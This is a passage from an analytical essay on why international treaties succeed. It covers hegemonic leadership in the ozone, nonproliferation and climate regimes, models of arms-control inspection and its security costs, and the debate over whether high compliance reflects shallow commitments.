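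The president's Council of Economic Advisers was sceptical at first, but it helped to settle the argument. In May it calculated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 deaths in the United States, with benefits exceeding costs by about 100 to 1. A further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. On 18 June President Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. Six days later he initialled every option that both the State Department and the EPA supported, overruling several members of his cabinet. The treaty that governments adopted in September largely matched the American objectives.

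In February 1987 two senators, John Chafee and Max Baucus, introduced bills that would have cut American production of CFCs and restricted imports from countries that did not do the same. The bills gave European exporters reason to worry about losing American customers, but neither had become law when the negotiators met in Montreal, and the US Trade Representative was among the officials trying to weaken the treaty. The threat of trade restrictions probably made delay look riskier to European governments. But they had other reasons to move, including the fear that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and nobody has isolated the effect of the bills.

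Europe was also too large for the United States to push very far. The protocol could take effect only when at least eleven countries with two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and the United States alone fell far short of that share. The final 50% cut was about half of what American officials had first wanted, a bigger compromise than a hegemon in the strict sense should have had to make.

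### Whether American leadership was more than self-interest

The Americans' reasons for leading were mostly domestic. Secretary of State George Shultz warned that if the talks failed, courts would probably force the EPA to restrict CFCs anyway, and American firms would then face rules that their competitors did not. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello 2019) describes the protocol as a way to impose on the rest of the world a level of protection that the United States already enforced at home. Rabe (2026) adds that some American companies were patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw an advantage in spreading their use through the treaty's trade restrictions and subsidies.

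The United States' response to acid rain in the same decade suggests that its interests decided whether it would lead. It was just as powerful when Canada sought its help, yet the Reagan administration stayed out of the 1985 sulphur protocol. Di Gregorio (2024) concludes in *The American Presidency's Discretionary Power in the Adoption of Bilateral and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that American power has not always served the global environment, mainly because national and international interests clashed.

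But interest alone does not explain the outcome on ozone. Norway and Sweden also favoured strong controls, but they could not get binding cuts into the 1985 framework convention. American support counted for more because the United States had a large share of the market and the biggest producer, and could plausibly act alone. Even with a benefit of 100 to 1, much of the cabinet still opposed a strong American position. If Hodel had won, the treaty would probably have required only a 20% cut, even though American interests and power would have been the same.

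The later history of the protocol supports Snidal and Keohane. By the 1990 London meeting, the treaty was growing stricter even though the United States, its original leader, wanted to move more slowly than Europe did. In 2007 a campaign that the Federated States of Micronesia had helped start led the parties to agree to an earlier phase-out of HCFCs. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius made the first proposal to cut HFCs. The resulting Kigali Amendment took effect in 2019, more than three years before the United States ratified it. However, Micronesia had large allies in 2007, including the United States, the European Union and Brazil. A small state could start the process because the institution already existed, but it still needed the support of countries with large markets.

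### How two enemies policed the spread of nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT together while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, try to explain why. They reject two common accounts of the treaty: that it is a grand bargain in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament, and that it is a cartel the nuclear powers forced on everyone else.

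Their own account combines the two. Most states would rather go without nuclear weapons if their neighbours do too. A few would build them regardless, and if they succeeded, their neighbours would reconsider. Somebody must therefore stop those few, which is feasible only because they are few. Both superpowers must cooperate in this, because if Washington punished a state for seeking a bomb while Moscow offered it protection, the punishment would fail and Moscow would gain an ally.

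Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states. They argue that the treaty could have come in the 1950s, but each superpower then saw advantages in letting some of its friends have nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China acquired the bomb and became much less obedient allies, France within NATO and China towards Moscow.

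In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that this explanation looks at proliferation in isolation. He thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American territory mattered more, because it gave both governments a reason to stabilise Europe. In his view, Moscow's chief concern was always West Germany. He cites a Soviet diplomat who said that a West German bomb would raise the danger of a third world war, while an Indian or Pakistani one would cause no serious tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, after West Germany had signed the NPT, Moscow did not criticise it. The United States made exceptions too. It temporarily set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

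The timing cannot settle this dispute, because the trouble with France and China and the growth of the Soviet arsenal both came in the 1960s. The Soviet reaction to India fits Nuti's account better, since a government that feared proliferation in general should have objected. But both accounts attribute the superpowers' cooperation to self-interest. Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *Forum, No. 8*, agree, and one of them, Vaynman, notes that allies could be harder to deal with than the enemy. In the mid-1970s, the United States organised a group of nuclear exporters to restrict sensitive sales. The Soviet Union supported it early, while Henry Kissinger complained that the Western European allies had been the most troublesome.

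The NPT shows that rivals can lead together even during an arms race, but the task was unusually convenient for them because they were restricting other countries' weapons and neither had to give up any of its own.

### What Washington offered and threatened

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, works out how much pressure each state required. Two neighbouring rivals each decide whether to build nuclear weapons, which costs c. If only one of them builds, it gains an advantage worth z and the other loses z. If both build, the advantages cancel out and each has simply spent c. Whatever its rival does, a state therefore does better by z − c if it builds. To win it over, the superpowers must offer a reward, a, for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty, d, for staying out, such that:

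a + d ≥ z − c

A fiercer local rivalry makes z larger, so it takes larger rewards or stronger threats to secure restraint. Suppose that the treaty's standard rewards and penalties are together worth 2 to every state. A country with z − c equal to 1 will join. One with z − c equal to 4 needs a further promise or threat worth 2. If z − c is 10, the superpowers may decide that bringing the country in would take too much, and instead leave it out and punish it.

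Verdier finds examples of all three kinds of country. Mexico, Peru and Senegal ratified quickly. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium for a bomb. The United States blocked the sale by threatening to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor then under construction, while promising to keep its troops in South Korea. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Verdier also reports that nuclear programmes in North Korea, Iraq and Iran sped up as Soviet security guarantees lost credibility and then ended. The theory would predict this when a leader withdraws, although each government also had other motives.

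Verdier's model counts access to civilian nuclear technology among the rewards for joining, which is doubtful. Vaynman, drawing on the work of Dane Swango, replies that the United States was already giving such help without requiring membership, so it gave states little reason to sign. If so, bilateral promises and threats did more to persuade states to join than Verdier's standard terms did.

Rebecca Davis Gibbons's *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022) argues that states accept nonproliferation commitments largely because of American efforts to persuade them, according to the Arms Control Association's review of the book. Gibbons sorts those efforts into low-cost diplomacy, high-cost diplomacy, inducements and coercion. How hard the United States has to work to persuade a state depends on how closely that state is tied to the American-led order.

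Gibbons's evidence includes the 1995 conference where members had to decide whether to extend the NPT indefinitely. Indonesia wanted to tie the extension to a ban on nuclear tests and other steps towards disarmament. By her account, the United States persuaded South Africa not to back these demands, and this split the bloc of non-aligned states. The treaty became permanent, and the states without nuclear weapons got no legally binding commitment in return. The United States looks much more like Snidal's coercive leader here than his benevolent one.

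The reviewers in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024) mostly accept that the United States was central, but dispute how it led and with what consequences. Nicholas Miller thinks Gibbons understates coercion, especially in 1995, and Michal Onderco thinks she gives too little credit to other states. S. M. Amadae objects that the book never shows that the regime did more good than harm, and counts the sanctions on Iraq and the 2003 invasion among the harms. Whether the treaty itself slowed the spread of nuclear weapons is a separate question.

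The effect of American pressure is also hard to isolate. States close to the United States often had American protection and shared its view of the world, so many of them might have joined with little persuasion. Washington also pressed hardest where it expected the most resistance, which can make pressure look less effective than it was. South Korea and Taiwan are stronger evidence that pressure worked, because both had begun to move towards nuclear weapons and stopped after specific American threats.

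Gibbons replies to her critics that the regime needs a hegemon, though not necessarily the United States. That would leave it vulnerable if no state is dominant. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, from January 2026, warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the cooperation behind the NPT. Dalton (2026) considers whether the United States, the regime's chief enforcer, might accept nuclear weapons in the hands of its friends, and examines the damage this would do to its alliances and to efforts to stop other states from acquiring them.

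### Climate policy without the largest economy

The United States has been an unreliable member of climate treaties. It stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026.

When the second US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect, no other government had followed. A month earlier, negotiators for the European Union's governments and parliament had agreed on a binding target to cut emissions to 90% below 1990 levels by 2040. Countries may meet a small part of that target with foreign carbon credits. By January, 172 countries had ratified the Kigali Amendment. Renewable energy was expanding rapidly, led by China, largely because it had become cheap.

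This is what Keohane would expect, but only if cooperation is measured by membership and new promises. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by almost 75% between 1990 and 2024, and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose by a record amount in 2024. Renewable energy has mostly met new demand and replaced little of the old supply. All of this happened before the latest withdrawal, and ten months is too short for that withdrawal to show up in emissions.

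The contrast between the ozone and climate treaties fits the theory, but differences in cost could also explain it. Countries cooperated deeply on ozone, where the United States led, and much less on climate, where it did not. Cutting CFCs brought the United States more benefits than costs, whereas Sunstein argues that Kyoto would have cost it far more than it gained. High costs could explain both why the United States refused to lead on climate and why other countries promised so little. In that case, leadership would be more a result of easy problems than a cause of success.

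### What would count against the theory

Researchers testing this view have to establish who had the power to lead, and how hard they tried, before looking at whether the treaty succeeded. Otherwise, they can easily find a powerful supporter behind any success and blame any failure on a lack of leadership.

On that standard, a deep treaty that worked without a dominant state would count against the original theory. The fur seal treaty comes close, because none of its four parties could have saved the herds alone or dictated terms to the other three. But four states can still be one of Snidal's small groups, so the case is evidence against the need for a single leader, not against the need for powerful states. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, suggests that powerful states are needed, since dozens of states have joined it but none of them has nuclear weapons.

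Gibbons's version would be weakened if states with similar security problems joined the NPT at about the same time whether or not the United States pressed them. Coe and Vaynman's version would be weakened if one superpower had regularly shielded states that the other was punishing and nuclear weapons had still spread no further than they did.

The American withdrawal from Paris is a test of this theory, but nobody knows the result yet. If the remaining members tighten their targets over the next decade and meet them, the largest economy was not essential. If they stay but loosen their targets and cite American competition as the reason, the theory will have been right about the treaty's depth, though wrong about participation.

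## The view that arms treaties depend on safe inspection

Barrett's model assumes that every country can see whether the others have cut their pollution. Governments cannot assume this about weapons, and they have more to lose if they are wrong. Cheating on an environmental treaty reduces the benefit that other members get from cuts they have paid for, whereas cheating on an arms treaty may make a country strong enough to threaten or defeat those that complied.

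Inspection can also be dangerous, because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may learn how to attack it. The 1911 sealing treaty carried less of this risk, since an officer who boarded a sealing ship learned little that would help his country in a war.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this danger is the main obstacle to arms treaties. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. In principle, two rivals could skip an arms race, settle their disputes on the terms the race would have produced, and share the savings. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a country can prove that it isn't arming by letting its rival inspect it. They try to explain why countries so often refuse inspection.

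### Coe and Vaynman's model

Two countries, A and B, are in a dispute. In each period, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as attacking B or building more weapons itself. If B accepts an offer, it may still try to arm in secret. An attempt costs B something and may fail. If it succeeds, A finds out at once, but by then B is strong enough to demand a larger share. If it fails, A might detect it, and is more likely to if B has admitted inspectors. Both sides know everything else, including what each would get from a conflict.

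In an arms control deal, B promises not to arm, and A promises B a better share than it would otherwise offer. The deal ends if A detects cheating.

Suppose the whole dispute is worth 100. Without a deal there is a conflict, which leaves A with 60 and B with 20 and destroys the other 20. If B managed to arm first, it would get 80 from a conflict. Each secret attempt to arm lowers B's payoff by 1 and has a 10% chance of success. If we ignore the slightly lower value of later payoffs, an attempt is worth 5 to B, because a 10% chance of gaining 60 is worth 6 and the attempt itself takes away 1.

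To deter B, A can offer it up to the whole 20 that the deal saves and threaten to take this away. B would lose the 20 if its attempt succeeded, or if it failed and A detected it. If t is A's chance of detecting a failed attempt, the threat is strong enough when:

20 × (0.1 + 0.9t) ≥ 5

So t must be at least 1/6, or about 17%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If A can meet it with its own spies and satellites, the two countries can make a "closed" deal, meaning one without inspectors. The requirement is higher for weapons that B could build quickly or that would change the balance of power more. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few secret bombs would change the balance less.

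If A's own sources are not good enough, B must let inspectors in, and what they learn may help A in a war. B can always expel them and try to arm. Trying is worth about 25 to B, which is a 10% chance of 80 plus a 90% chance of 20, minus 1 for the attempt. The deal has to leave B at least that much, so A can get at most 75. If inspections raised what A could win by attacking from 60 to 70, A would still prefer the deal. If they raised it to 80, A would attack, and B, foreseeing this, would keep the inspectors out. The security requirement is therefore that inspections must not make attacking better for A than the deal. If deterring B from arming takes more inspection than B can safely allow, no level of inspection works.

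Coe and Vaynman show that some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspectors could learn nothing except whether B was complying. With good enough inspections, A would notice a violation immediately and could respond as it would have without a deal. But this result depends on the two sides agreeing about what each would get from a conflict. If A expected to get 60 from a conflict and B expected 50, no division of 100 could satisfy both, and better inspections would not help.

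The trade-off is worse for some weapons and countries than for others. Inspectors could check a ban on making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb, by visiting a few large plants. To check a ban on turning that material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases, because the work is quick, takes little space and looks like ordinary explosives testing. Inspections are also more threatening to a dictatorship whose army runs the plants than to a country with a free press and civilian owners, because the dictatorship has more to hide near the sites inspectors visit.

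### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations, which they chose because the periods, weapons and countries differ widely. The arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The agency that had concealed the weapons programmes also handled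 his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether an inspection request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

The recordings are good evidence of Saddam's motives. But Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off there would have been no war, which is harder to support. Inspections were so dangerous to Saddam because Washington already wanted to remove him, and Washington might have found another reason to invade. The case also shows that a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a country is complying is a remedy only if the inspected country believes its enemy has no spies among the inspectors.

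Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors and did not need them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new one. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Armies could expand quickly by calling up men who had already served.

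Inspectors could have checked limits on these forces too. The Allies had kept inspectors in Germany after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought this had worked. But Britain would not accept inspectors itself. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers feared that if France found out, it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried that inspections would show Japan too much about the defences of the Philippines.

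During the Cold War, the superpowers chose what to limit based on what they could check. In the early 1960s they could not agree on how many inspections to allow for underground nuclear tests, so they banned tests everywhere except underground. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections in both countries. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman report that American officials privately decided they could not accept such inspections of American factories either. By the time the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement (SALT I) in 1972, they could count missile silos and submarines by satellite, so the agreement limited these launchers and not the missiles themselves.

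Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the change, but they note that the Soviet Union had fewer weapons than the United States in 1964, so a freeze would have left it behind. This comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of better monitoring.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is stronger evidence. It eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of them on mobile launchers that could move at night and avoid detection by satellites. The United States at first demanded the right to inspect any site at any time, but its officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America, including at civilian sites such as breakfast cereal factories.

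Inspection was difficult partly because a Soviet plant had made both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The first stages of the two missiles were identical. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure a missile's second stage inside its closed canister, which was enough to distinguish the two missiles without revealing much else. Soviet political leaders concluded that inspections would mainly expose waste and disorder in their armed forces, which would embarrass the generals but hardly change the balance of power. The two sides were still disputing inspection less than a month before the signing, after they had agreed on the limits.

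### Which technologies are easiest to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the severity of the trade-off depends on two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an inspector can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how quickly they could convert a civilian version to military use. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in a state's civilian economy and armed forces. When integration is high, inspectors are more likely to see things unrelated to the treaty.

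The two properties give four predictions:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Best prospects (long-range missiles since 1970) | Modest prospects, relying on intelligence or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles) |
| Low distinguishability | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections (nuclear and chemical technology) | A "dead zone" where agreements fail (cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since 1970, modern biotechnology) |

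Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time. Spacecraft are an especially useful example because the technology changed while the rivals stayed the same. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet one was for. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. By the late 1970s, both armed forces and many industries depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans had no safe way to prove that it wasn't one. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, although the superpowers worked out how to inspect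 missiles in the same years.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But nuclear plants are few and separate from most other military and industrial activity, so inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's other forces. This helps explain why so many states accept inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers wanted for their own reasons. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear firms, but it did not object that the inspectors would endanger its other defences. It also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

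Unlike Coe and Vaynman, Vaynman and Volpe attribute the change between 1964 and 1972 to Soviet nuclear missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for spacecraft and nuclear missiles. By 1971 it was putting the missiles in underground silos and launching spacecraft on different rockets from known sites, so analysts could easily tell the two apart. Both explanations are probably partly right, since better cameras help analysts tell missiles from space rockets only if the two look different.

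The pattern fits the theory, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention, the only agreement in the dead zone, as support because it has no good means of verification. A prediction of "modest prospects" fits both success and failure. Only two cases are in the group with the best prospects, and both involve the same two superpowers.

### The biological and chemical weapons conventions

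Vaynman and Volpe's theory offers a reason why the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not. Modern biotechnology is in the dead zone, where military and peaceful uses are hard to tell apart and inspections could reveal too much about other weapons. Some dangerous organisms also have peaceful uses, and they are invisible to the naked eye. Military and peaceful uses of chemicals are hard to tell apart too, but chemical weapons had only a narrow military role, so inspectors would learn less about other weapons. The main danger was to trade secrets, and the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect them.

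This explanation is not entirely clear. Vaynman and Volpe describe both chemical and biological weapons as confined to specialised military units, and both civilian industries as spread throughout the economy, yet they rate only modern biotechnology as highly integrated. Timing could also explain why only the chemical convention includes inspections. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its own territory until the late 1980s, so the biological convention could not have included them in 1972. By the time governments finished the chemical convention, the Soviet government had changed its position.

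But timing cannot explain why the biological convention still has no inspectors. According to a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, which Coe and Vaynman cite, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, after it had learned of the enormous Soviet programme. Few governments had better reason to want inspections, but its main concern was that they would reveal too much about its own biodefence work.

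The same worry arose during the chemical weapons talks. In 1984 the US defence secretary's office wanted inspectors to have access to every military or government-owned site. The State Department, the intelligence agencies and the military chiefs objected that the Soviet Union could then enter sensitive American sites unrelated to chemical weapons by making a complaint.

The contrast between the secret Soviet programme and the supervised destruction of chemical stockpiles suggests that inspection matters. But it is much easier to watch a government destroy weapons it has declared than to find weapons it has hidden.

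### How domestic upheaval can open the way

Technology usually changes slowly, so it cannot easily explain why rivals suddenly accept inspections they have refused for years. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can prompt this change. In this view, arms control agreements become more likely when upheaval makes a rival's intentions harder to predict. Vaynman counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states.

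Suppose a government believes there is only a 10% chance that its rival would keep an agreement. The government would gain 10 if the rival kept it. Inspections would prevent any loss from cheating, but they would expose secrets, a loss of 4. The expected gain is 1, which is less than that loss, so the agreement is not worthwhile. If a new leader takes power in the rival country and the government raises its estimate to 50%, the expected gain rises to 5, and the agreement becomes worthwhile. The government still does not trust its rival, but it is no longer sure that an agreement would fail. Vaynman calls this path "risking", and it leads to heavily monitored agreements.

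"Hedging" starts from the opposite situation, in which two governments expect each other to show restraint and may rely on an informal understanding. Suppose undetected cheating would do 8 units of harm to one of them, while exchanging reports would do it 1 unit of harm and prevent half the damage from cheating. If the chance of cheating is only 10%, the reports prevent 0.4 units of harm on average, which is less than they cause. At 50% they prevent 2, so the governments sign a formal agreement with light monitoring.

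The INF Treaty is Vaynman's opening example of risking. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers met in Miami and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's falling popularity, the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Neither government was confident about the other, but both had reason to doubt their earlier pessimism. The book also examines agreements between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Egypt.

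This account can be combined with Coe and Vaynman's. The change of leaders in Moscow gave Washington a reason to try an agreement, and the factory scanner helped make one safe. But upheaval can also end treaties. Political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the naval limits in the 1930s, even though battleships were still easy to see. Vaynman's argument concerns upheaval that makes a rival's intentions harder to judge, not upheaval that makes the rival plainly hostile. Other governments may find it difficult to tell the two apart at the time.

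### New START

New START's expiry in February 2026 is a test of whether safe inspection is enough to sustain a treaty. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces for years, then agreed to pause the visits in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The visits never resumed. In 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, complaining that its own did not have equal access. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he said Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. The United States responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

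Both countries nevertheless said they would respect the treaty's main limits, and they largely did. The limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years, much like one of Coe and Vaynman's closed deals. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, says in The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that American intelligence can tell without Russian help whether Russia is keeping its promises. But satellites can count missile silos more easily than the warheads inside a missile, and American officials thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit.

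New START lapsed because the United States and Russia had not negotiated a successor. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had used in 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia offered to keep observing the limits, but its offer did not include verification. Liang reports that Washington wanted a treaty that also covered China's growing arsenal and Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, in which Russia has a large advantage. Better inspection of the weapons New START already covered would not have met either demand.

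The loss of inspections still made the treaty harder to defend in Washington. In January 2026, two senior Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to the secretary of state that the treaty no longer advanced meaningful arms control, citing Russia's suspension of inspections among their reasons (Mast 2026). The war in Ukraine may also have made inspections more dangerous for Russia, since the inspectors would have come from a country arming its enemy.

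Inspection can do little when governments disagree about the limits themselves, as China's position shows. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. This gives China less reason to accept a cap, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the three countries met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump said that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders set no timetable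 for the dialogue.

### Whether inspection is only an excuse

The end of New START supports the old objection that arms treaties fail for political reasons and that governments use inspection as an excuse. Nancy Gallagher and other scholars of verification have long considered domestic politics the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman's own material contains some evidence for this. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame. Soviet generals who warned that inspectors would endanger the country were partly protecting their own reputations.

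Coe and Vaynman reply that most domestic arguments over arms control are about how much monitoring is enough. If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a government could demand as much monitoring as its most suspicious politicians wanted, and its rival would have no reason to refuse. In their view, hawks can block a treaty because the inspections that would satisfy them are unsafe. They add that even people who want military superiority should prefer to get it through a treaty, which would cost less than an arms race.

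This answers opponents who fear cheating, but not those who expect to win an arms race, because a rival is unlikely to give up an advantage it believes it can keep. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out disagreements about each side's prospects by assuming that both sides know what a conflict would bring.

Private records are the best evidence that inspection is not always an excuse. British ministers discussed their empty stores in secret cabinet papers, and a 1951 CIA study weighed what each superpower would learn from inspecting the other. Officials had little reason to invent a pretext for their own colleagues. In the INF talks, governments were still arguing over inspection after they had settled the limits, which suggests that it was a real obstacle. For New START, the public record suggests that the obstacle was political, because neither the war in Ukraine nor China's smaller arsenal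 was a problem inspectors could solve.

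## Whether successful treaties change what states do

The United States and Russia largely kept to New START's limits for years after inspections stopped. The treaty may have restrained them, or they may not have wanted more warheads than it allowed. Most treaties with good compliance records raise the same doubt, because states may have promised only what they were going to do anyway. If so, the five explanations cover why governments sign treaties but not whether treaties protect the ozone layer or slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

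### Good compliance with easy promises

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue for the second reading in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They reply to what they call the managerial school, which includes Chayes and Chayes. Its members blame most breaches on vague wording, weak administration, or social and economic changes that governments could not control. They recommend technical and financial help, better dispute settlement, and more openness about what each party is doing.

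Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly keep their agreements, but doubt that this record predicts compliance with harder treaties. They imagine a school board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals. Her district's orchestras make no more mistakes in concerts than those in a neighbouring district that kept its rehearsals, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearsed less may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect the members to break. A high rate of compliance therefore means little unless we also know the treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

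Their model shows why deeper treaties should need more enforcement. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. The further they agree to cut, the more each could gain by breaking its promise, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. At an interest rate of 5%, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to make both countries keep to a 5% cut. But even a threat to end cooperation forever can sustain a cut of only about 37%. A larger cut would leave both countries better off, but neither could rely on the other to keep to it.

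Many arms agreements have been shallow in this sense. SALT I froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. SALT II required cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%.

The INF Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) fit the argument less well. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and START cut strategic warheads by about 40%, yet neither provided for penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts look deep only in comparison with what the old Soviet system would have done, and that this system no longer existed. This is a fair point about START, which was signed months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but a weaker one about the INF Treaty, signed in 1987. This answer also makes the argument hard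 to refute, because its defenders can always attribute a deep treaty without penalties to a change in what the governments wanted.

Trade is a better example for Downs and colleagues. Members of GATT, the old world trade agreement, used authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed in the early 1990s to remove many more trade barriers, they also created the World Trade Organization, which approves retaliation automatically unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues think governments would not have accepted the deeper commitments without the stronger enforcement.

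### What the 1988 estimates imply about Montreal

Downs and colleagues also count the Montreal Protocol as shallow, despite its apparently large cuts. The 1988 American estimates that FAO cites are again the most striking evidence for this. In billions of dollars, they were:

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States makes the cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
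| United States makes them as part of the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Acting alone would have brought the United States about $65 for every dollar it spent. Other countries' cuts brought it a further $2,200 billion, more than 60% of its total benefit. How much of that to credit to the treaty depends on what those countries would have done without it. If they would have made all the same cuts, the treaty added nothing. If they would have made cuts worth half as much, the treaty brought the United States about $1,100 billion, more than fifty times what the country spent.

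We cannot tell from the estimates which is closer to the truth, because they cover only American costs and benefits. Other rich countries may have had equally good reasons to act. According to FAO, American costs were relatively high because the United States had already banned most CFC aerosols, which suggests that European countries still had cheap cuts to make. But European governments resisted limits for years, which is hard to explain if they were ready to act alone.

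It is even less likely that poorer countries would have acted alone. A government that wanted affordable refrigeration and had little money to spend on preventing cancers decades later could reasonably have gone on using CFCs. Leakage could also have reduced the benefit of acting alone. An estimate from 1988 can cover only the treaty's original terms, which required a 50% cut, so it doesn't show whether countries would have phased out CFCs completely by themselves.

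### Whether countries cut CFCs voluntarily

In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) examined cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s, before the Montreal Protocol was in force, to test whether governments were already doing what suited them. Economic theory predicts that if each government decides alone how much of a public good to supply, richer countries will supply more. After allowing for differences in how much countries valued the ozone layer, Murdoch and Sandler found that the cuts rose almost in a straight line with national income, and concluded that this was consistent with each country acting alone. Downs and colleagues quote an earlier version of this work, which suggested that the treaty might be more symbolic than cooperative.

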